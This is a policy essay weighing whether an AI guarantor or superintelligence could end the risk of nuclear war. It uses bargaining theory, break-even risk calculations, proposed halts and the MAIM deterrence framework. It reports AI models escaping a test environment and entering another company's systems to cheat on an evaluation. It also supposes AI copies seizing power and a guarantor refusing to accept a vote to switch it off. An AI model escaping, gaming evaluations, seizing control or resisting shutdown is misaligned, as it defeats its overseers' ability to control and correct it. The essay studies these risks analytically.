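Fearon's and Powell's work helps explain how this can succeed. Rivals do not need an enforcer if power shifts slowly compared with the losses from war. A state that rises slowly has many years in which it is still weak enough to want to make concessions, and these may persuade its rival not to attack. Limits on new weapons can slow the shifts, and inspections can reassure each side that no sudden one is coming. An enforcer is even less necessary where former enemies, such as France and Germany, no longer want to fight.

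The American system that Deudney uses as an example lasted 74 years and ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Mutual restraint leaves its members able to fight. That ability protects them from a tyrant, but over many centuries one of them may decide to use it.

### The case for an AI guarantor

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a single decision-making body at the highest level in the world, which no rival can challenge. It could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a machine, and it need not interfere with most of what people do. *Freeing Thucydides*, a short and openly speculative essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests two ways AI could lead to a singleton. One country might use AI to outgrow all the others, or rival countries might agree to hand their military power to an AI that enforces a settlement among them.

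The argument for the second route starts from Fearon's point that there is nearly always a deal both sides prefer to war, but such deals often fail because no one can enforce them. Groups of states have created enforcers before. The American states gave military power to a federal government, and members of the European Union accept its courts. But rival great powers have never had a global body they would trust with their weapons. The officials of such a body would come from particular countries, and somebody could bribe or threaten them. Even if the first officials were honest, their successors might not be.

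An AI could have advantages that no human official has. Its makers might be able to build it to follow published rules and ignore orders from any government, including their own. It could examine each side's military secrets and reveal only whether anyone was cheating. The sides could also inspect it far more closely than they could inspect a person. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that they might train it together and keep joint custody of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

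A superintelligence would also not have to die or retire. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. People's values change during their lives and are lost when they die, but a computer can store an AI's values as data, keep many copies and correct any that differ from the rest. Suppose there are nine copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year. If engineers restore the corrupted copies every year, the chance that a majority are corrupted in the same year is about one in 80 million.

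This protects a goal against decay but does not make it a good one, because nine faithful copies of a badly written rule all contain the same flaws.

The guarantor's job could be narrow. An advocate of a long pause in AI development proposes that it prevent great powers from invading one another and stop anyone from building superintelligence or other extremely dangerous weapons, leaving everything else to national governments. Russell wanted similar limits for his world government. *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short* (Trainer, 2005) reports that he thought it should have only the powers needed to prevent war, and should not interfere with any country's religion, economy or political system.

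Even with a narrow job, the guarantor would have to be able to defeat any great power, and probably several together. Otherwise a government could leave the agreement and switch off the guarantor's sensors and weapons on its territory, and the other parties would be no safer than they were before it.

### Who would build it, and who would join?

A government that built the guarantor alone would be asking its rivals to trust an American or Chinese machine with the power to defeat them. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that building it jointly, the obvious alternative, might not be enough. Examining an AI's weights does not show how it will behave, one party could secretly sabotage the training, and any tool for checking the AI would also need to be checked.

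The essay replies that the parties can accept the deal without certainty, as long as they think it is better than the alternative. The more dangerous they think the alternative is, the more doubt they can accept. Suppose peace under deterrence is worth $45 to a state (half of $100, less $5 for its forces). Joining is worth $50, or nothing if the rival has secretly gained control of the guarantor. The state should then join only if it puts the chance of sabotage below 10%. If it also thinks deterrence has a one-in-five chance of ending in a ruinous war that leaves it with nothing, deterrence is worth only $36, and it could accept up to a 28% chance of sabotage.

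Governments would also have to hand over their weapons in some order, which was the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Doing it gradually would help. Fearon showed that states can bargain peacefully over sources of power, such as territory, as long as each concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. But Powell found that a sudden jump in the odds can cause a war. At some point the guarantor would become strong enough to defeat a great power that changed its mind, and a government with any doubts about the machine would have to stop the process before then.

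The strongest state might have the least reason to join. By Fearon's argument, it should still accept a deal that reflects its advantage, since even a war it won would do it harm. But the states could reach that deal only if the others agreed about how large the advantage was. Each government would know more about its own secret AI projects than about its rivals', and might exaggerate them to get better terms. A government that thought it was about to win the AI race might wait instead of joining.

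States would also disagree about how long a settlement should reflect today's balance of power. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that a settlement would favor whoever held power at the time. India, for example, might reasonably expect to be much stronger in fifty years and refuse an agreement that permanently reflected its current position. A fair settlement could let each country's share change with its population or economy, but the parties would then have to bargain over the formula.

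A guarantor would also have to deal with nuclear-armed states outside the great powers. Letting North Korea keep its arsenal, for example, would leave part of the risk in place. The guarantor could offer security and money in return for disarmament. If a government refused, the guarantor or its sponsors would have to tolerate the arsenal or attack it, and an attack could start the war the guarantee was meant to prevent.

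### Could anyone trust it?

The case for an AI guarantor depends on knowing what an AI will do once nobody can overrule it, and today's methods are a long way from making that possible. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that in September 2026 the alignment science lead at Anthropic, a leading AI company, complained that the company had no plan for alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The same researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10%. Gunitsky cautions that such a figure expresses personal confidence, unlike the odds in a lottery.

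Anthropic has complete access to its own models and no reason to hide their flaws from itself. Inspectors from rival governments would have to look for deliberate sabotage in a much more powerful system, and would probably get only one chance to be right. Nobody is proposing to hand over the world's weapons next year, and inspection methods may be far better in fifty years, but the argument for a guarantor currently relies on methods that do not exist.

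Threatening an AI is not a good substitute for understanding it. Gunitsky doubts that states could deter a dangerous AI as they deter one another. An AI has no cities or people to lose, and the threat of being switched off might not deter it, especially if copies of it existed elsewhere. He gives the example of OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and got into another company's systems to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody had found a way to deter them in advance.

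Gunitsky thinks the relationship between governments and their armies is a better comparison. A government needs an army strong enough to defend it, but a strong army can overthrow it. Rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over competent ones and divide the command, which makes the army worse at fighting. The designers of a guarantor would face a similar choice. They could limit its powers, but every limit would make the guarantor easier for a state to defy.

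Russell answered the same worry by saying that civilian governments had usually kept control of their armies, even in Nazi Germany. Trainer points out that Russell was more suspicious in *Power* (1938), where he warned that police forces tend to become undesirably independent if nobody checks them. Individual soldiers in a national army can also refuse an illegal order, whereas if a guarantor consisted of many copies of one AI, they might all obey it or all refuse.

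The parties would also have to decide who could switch the guarantor off. If the United States, China and Russia could each do it alone, any of them could end the agreement whenever it wanted to attack. If all three had to agree, one could keep a malfunctioning guarantor running because the malfunction favoured it. If any two were enough, two of them could remove the guarantor and attack the third. Adding more countries to the vote might make a conspiracy harder, but it would also slow the response to a dangerous fault. And a guarantor able to defeat all the great powers might not accept the result of the vote, so the parties could have created a tyrant they could not remove.

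A trustworthy guarantor may still be possible despite these difficulties, but most of the trust has to exist before the guarantor does. Governments that trusted one another enough to build it together might already be able to disarm much further without it.

### Does it have to be superintelligent?

A guarantor has to be stronger than the states it polices, but not necessarily much smarter than people. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that "a billion saintly human-level AIs might suffice" if they could hold military power and the parties trusted them. The advocate of a long pause similarly proposes that a large population of AIs about as capable as talented humans watch for forbidden weapons and enforce the peace while people take perhaps a century to decide whether to build anything more intelligent.

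This would avoid some of the hardest problems. People have long experience judging minds of roughly their own ability, but almost none judging minds far beyond it. Enforcing a few rules is also easier than designing a safe successor, so a mind might be good enough to enforce the rules even if it couldn't be relied on to design the successor. The AIs could also check one another, as officials do.

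Using many human-level AIs would not by itself make them safe. If there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would make it seize power, there is still a 1% chance that a billion copies of it would seize power together. Using several models from different countries would help if their flaws were unrelated, but today's companies train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text. If every nuclear power cooperated with disarmament, the AIs would mostly have to inspect and guard. It is unclear whether they could disarm a state that resisted, because disabling hundreds of hidden missiles before anyone could fire them is much harder and might require abilities that no human military has.

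Even a guarantor made of human-level AIs would go well beyond tool AI, because it would control the world's most powerful weapons, decide for itself when a state had broken the rules, and act against that state's wishes. A world that banned superintelligence but allowed such a guarantor would still have given up human control over war.

Some weaker enforcers would stay closer to tools. An international body run by people could use AI to analyse satellite images and inspectors' reports, and vote on how to respond. This would be roughly Russell's reformed United Nations with better intelligence, and it would need a way around the great powers' vetoes. Governments could also deposit money or other assets that they would lose automatically if they broke an agreement. In the earlier example, the rising state stands to gain $13 by fighting for a better deal, so a deposit worth more than $13 would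 hold it to its promise, as long as it could not take the deposit back by force.

A deposit would probably be too weak for the most important disputes. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and Russia kept fighting in Ukraine. But a deposit might work for smaller promises, such as allowing an inspection on time or reporting a missile test. An enforcer of this kind could make arms control more durable without removing any country's missiles, and the great powers would still rely on deterrence to prevent war with each other.

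## Is the risk of war a good reason to build a superintelligence?

If no weaker enforcer can replace deterrence, the risk of nuclear war will keep adding up for as long as rival great powers exist. Building a superintelligence would be dangerous, but people would face that danger once, and if the attempt succeeded, the machine might keep the peace from then on. A constant yearly risk, however small, eventually adds up to more than the risk of any single gamble that has some chance of success. By this reasoning, a world that hopes to last for a very long time should eventually take that gamble.

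The argument rests on the distinction between state risks and step risks that Bostrom drew in 2014. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he restates it by comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works it adds many healthy years. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe, while a world that refuses to build superintelligence would still be in danger.

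### How much of Bostrom's case depends on war

In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that cured ageing could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everybody instead, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

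Very little of this gain comes from preventing war. The nuclear specialists in the Persuasion Tournament put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at about 0.11% a year. If such a catastrophe killed exactly a tenth, each person's yearly chance of dying in one would be 0.011%, compared with 2.5% from all causes in Bostrom's model. A superintelligence that prevented these wars and did nothing else would lengthen the average life by less than 0.5%. People who cared only about living longer should then accept at most a 0.4% chance that it kills everyone. If such wars would kill a third of humanity on average, that limit would rise to about 1.5%.

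The model also counts only people already alive. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he had planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk as well, but had put this off and might never do it. He also told a reader that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. So the 97% is not his view of how much risk humanity should take. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and writes that the race to superintelligence affects his own chances of reaching 65.

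### When waiting becomes as dangerous as building

Anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive needs a different calculation. If building carries a risk *B*, and each year of waiting carries a risk *p*, waiting becomes as dangerous as building after *T* years, where

*T* = ln(1 − *B*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

Ord's *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at 10%, a figure cited in *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, and the chance of one from nuclear war at 0.1%. On these estimates, the world could wait about 10,500 years before the accumulated risk from nuclear war matched the risk from building a superintelligence. If we instead count wars that kill a tenth of humanity, at 0.11% a year, the wait falls to about 96 years.

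| Risk of building | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war, Ord (0.001% a year) | Extinction from nuclear war, specialists (0.007% a year) | Nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, specialists (0.11% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 years | 140 years | 9 years |
| 10% | 10,500 years | 1,500 years | 96 years |
| 25% | 28,800 years | 4,100 years | 261 years |
| 50% | 69,300 years | 9,900 years | 630 years |

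The figure of 96 years is misleading because the calculation treats a war that kills 800 million people as being as bad as the end of humanity. Someone who only counts deaths should give such a war a tenth of the weight of extinction, and so wait about 900 years. Someone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent should give the war even less weight, apart from the chance that it ends in extinction. By the specialists' forecasts, that chance is about one in 15, which again gives the 1,500 years in the middle column.

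Future wars may be deadlier than these rates assume. But even if Ord's rate for nuclear war were ten times too low, the break-even point would still be more than 1,000 years away. For someone mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, nuclear war is therefore a weak reason to accept a 10% risk from building a superintelligence this century. It becomes a strong one only if that risk falls to 1% or less, or if one thinks losing a tenth of humanity is nearly as bad as losing everyone.

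The formula also favors building a superintelligence, because it assumes that success would end the risk of war completely. A superintelligence that obeyed a single government might instead help it win wars, and rival governments might each end up with their own. If success had only a 50% chance of ending the risk of war, the 96 years would become 182.

A superintelligence might also prevent disasters other than war. Engineered diseases, for example, may be a larger danger than nuclear weapons, and counting them would bring the break-even point closer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) includes such dangers in the trade-off and recommends steps that help whether superintelligence comes early or late, such as AI safety research.

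### What waiting could buy

Building later is usually an option. If research makes building a superintelligence safer, waiting lowers the risk from building it while the risk of war accumulates. In a simple model Bostrom cites, the best time to build is when another year of research would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as another year of waiting would lower the chance of surviving that long. If building now carries a 10% risk, the model gives these delays.

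| Research cuts the remaining risk by | Best delay at Ord's rate for nuclear war | Best delay if wars that kill a tenth of humanity count in full |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 66 years (risk then 0.01%) | 22 years (risk then 1%) |
| 1% a year | 460 years (risk then 0.1%) | 1 year (risk then 9.9%) |

When the risk of war is given a heavy weight, waiting decades to build a superintelligence is still worthwhile if safety research progresses quickly, but there is almost no reason to wait if it progresses slowly. Nobody knows how quickly it will progress, so people who agree about the danger of war could still disagree about when to build one.

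The best delays in Bostrom's own model are much shorter, since 2.5% of the people it counts die in each year of waiting. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately when the risk starts at 10%, wait about eight months when it starts at 20%, and wait about nine years when it starts at 50%. He also expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and fairly rapid for about a year before it slows. He therefore suggests moving quickly to the point where a superintelligence is possible and pausing briefly before using it. This plan is reasonable for a developer with no close rivals, but between great powers the pause would come when the owner was most tempted to use the superintelligence and its rivals were most afraid of it.

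Waiting may also make it possible to find out whether the attempt is safe. Suppose the 10% means that nobody yet knows whether the only available design has a fatal flaw, and that in 50 years a test will detect nine such flaws out of ten. Waiting for the test, and building only if the design passes, reduces the chance of building a flawed superintelligence from 10% to about 1%. At the specialists' rate, the 50 years add a 0.35% chance of extinction through nuclear war. They also add a 5% chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity. That is a serious risk, but many people would accept it to avoid most of a 10% chance of extinction.

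The test is useful only because the people who waited can still decide either way, since a government can lift a ban on superintelligence but nobody can undo an extinction. Bostrom doubts that lifting the ban would be so easy in practice. A world authority that intended to launch a superintelligence might keep postponing it, like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water. Even if each generation wanted a superintelligence eventually, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer leaving the gamble to the next.

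### Halts and how they might break

Most of the prominent people who oppose building a superintelligence soon do not want to wait forever. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries spend the extra years solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the changes reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that AI Futures Project thinks people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it.

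Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so they want a worldwide ban with no end date. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building one after a very long delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how a halt might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, track specialised AI chips, and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban in the US Congress (*AI 185 Preference Cascade*).

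The risk of war is a weak objection to the shorter of these delays. A ten-year delay adds about a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, and about a 2.4% chance of one that kills at least 10 million people. The risk becomes a serious objection if the halt lasts for centuries.

But armed rivals would have to keep to a halt for all that time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call a voluntary moratorium implausible because militaries want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that even good verification would not address the commitment problem. Bostrom adds that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a halt, so progress would be sudden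 and harder to control once it ended.

Halting development of superintelligence can be riskier than continuing if the halt is likely to collapse. Suppose a careful attempt to build it today would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, while a scramble after a halt collapsed would carry a 30% risk. If the halt has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 63% chance of collapsing within a century, which makes the chance of catastrophe 19% even if no war occurs. If the yearly chance of collapse is 0.2%, the chance of catastrophe is only about 5%. However, companies and countries are already racing to build it, so the risk of building now may be closer to 30% than 10%.

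The break-even formula also leaves out a connection between the two dangers. To maintain a halt for 300 years, the United States, China and Russia would have to inspect one another's computers, settle accusations of cheating and resist breaking out of the agreement, through many changes of government. Countries that could do this would probably also be less likely to fight a nuclear war. The superpowers kept several arms treaties while remaining enemies, so a durable halt could coexist with today's risk of war for centuries, but this seems less likely than a world with neither or one in which both problems have eased.

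### Could the attempt itself start a war?

An enforcer would have to be able to defeat any great power, so a government would have good reason to stop a rival from building one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger already exists. A state loses its security if a rival builds and controls a superintelligence, and may lose everything if the rival fails to control it, so it is better off disabling the project first. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

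They describe a ladder of possible attacks. A government would begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt the software or the training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or their power supply through the internet, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They argue that defence would be difficult because an underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to explain the ladder to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people and nobody mistakes it for the start of a larger war.

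If MAIM works, it enforces a halt without a treaty, but it does so by attacking a nuclear power's territory or threatening to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the idea interesting but thinks it depends on several assumptions that may not hold. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that the United States or China might fear subjugation if it thought the other was close to superintelligence, and that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

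False alarms could also be a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which helps to hide sabotage. That could also lead a company to mistake an ordinary bug for foreign sabotage, and its government might retaliate for an attack that never happened. In any case, Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, so at best it postpones the decision about whether to build a superintelligence.

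How far a government would go to stop a rival depends on whether it thinks its nuclear weapons would still protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about sensors that reveal submarines, AI that locates every mobile missile, and missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that countries with superintelligence will completely dominate those without it. Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks a well-prepared nuclear power could defeat an attempt to disarm it by using decoys, random movements and computers cut off from outside networks, and that no attacker could rehearse the strike under real conditions. In the same collection, Karl Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe. A government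 that wrongly expected to lose its ability to retaliate might still attack while it could.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether AI could disable a nuclear arsenal, but think the world would be in danger either way. If it can't, the country that wins the AI race still won't be able to rule the world, but it may win more proxy wars and so have less reason to avoid them. If it can, threatened states will take desperate precautions before they lose their weapons. They might let more officers order a launch in case assassins kill the president, or build systems that fire automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the order. A weak state might hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, hoping that fear of nuclear winter would deter an attacker. Each of these precautions would make an accidental war more likely,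 perhaps years before anyone had a superintelligence.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) turns this into a general objection to racing. If a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason to race, and governments care most about survival, then rivals have the strongest possible reason to prevent it by force. The same objection applies to building a superintelligence to end war. A machine could guarantee peace only if it were strong enough to defeat a great power, so the more likely it seems to succeed, the more dangerous it is for one country to build it alone.

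A war over AI may still be unlikely. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the probability low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If so, the danger would continue after the first country built AGI, because that country might attack others to stay ahead.

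Specialists disagree about whether going faster makes the race more or less dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection as Fearon that the worst period is before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has, so a quick and open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage answers that haste is already making companies careless. In a comment on *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, Yudkowsky expects each side to accept a little more risk of losing control whenever it fears falling behind, until one accepts too much. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making countries better able to withstand whatever their rivals do with AI, rather than changing the speed of the race.

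If the attempt to build a superintelligence carried a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, it would add as much risk as the world would otherwise run in 47 years. If the superintelligence itself has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the added risk of war would move the break-even point in the table's last column from 96 years to about 142. Building it jointly would avoid much of this danger, but the great powers do not trust each other enough to do that.

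### Rulers nobody can remove

A superintelligence that prevented war could still be a disaster if it kept a dictatorship in power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Dictatorships have always had some chance to change, because dictators die and depend on soldiers and officials who might turn against them. Stalin's death in 1953 and Mao's in 1976 both led to less brutal government. A regime whose police, army and chief adviser were all loyal copies of one AI might never get such a chance.

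Giving rulers an enforcer that nobody could defeat could go wrong even if the rulers were not cruel. After defeating Napoleon, Europe's monarchs cooperated to prevent another great war, and for several decades they succeeded. They also used their armies to protect one another's thrones. Austria crushed a constitutional government in Naples in 1821, and France did the same in Spain in 1823. If those monarchs had owned such an enforcer, Europe might have had no more great wars or successful revolutions. Most of their subjects, and many of the monarchs, would have thought the arrangement reasonable.

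A permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, so the risk of building a superintelligence should include it. If a superintelligence has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of locking in terrible rulers or values, the total risk is 19%. At Ord's rate for nuclear war, this raises the break-even point from 10,500 years to about 21,000.

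Tyranny would remain a danger without superintelligence. Bostrom warns that enforcing a worldwide halt might require controls that push the world towards totalitarianism, and ordinary AI can already help a police state watch its citizens. But a government that relies on people and limited tools can be overthrown, or defeated by a rival. The competition among great powers that makes nuclear war possible also prevents any one of them from imposing its system on everyone.

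The designers of an enforcer could try to limit the danger by giving it a fixed term, say 50 years, after which it would lose its powers unless most countries renewed them. A bad settlement would then last for decades instead of forever. But states that expected the term to end would start preparing for that, much as Germany's leaders before 1914 anticipated a stronger Russia. The easier it is to dismiss an enforcer, the less confident countries can be that it will prevent war in later centuries, which was the reason for building it.
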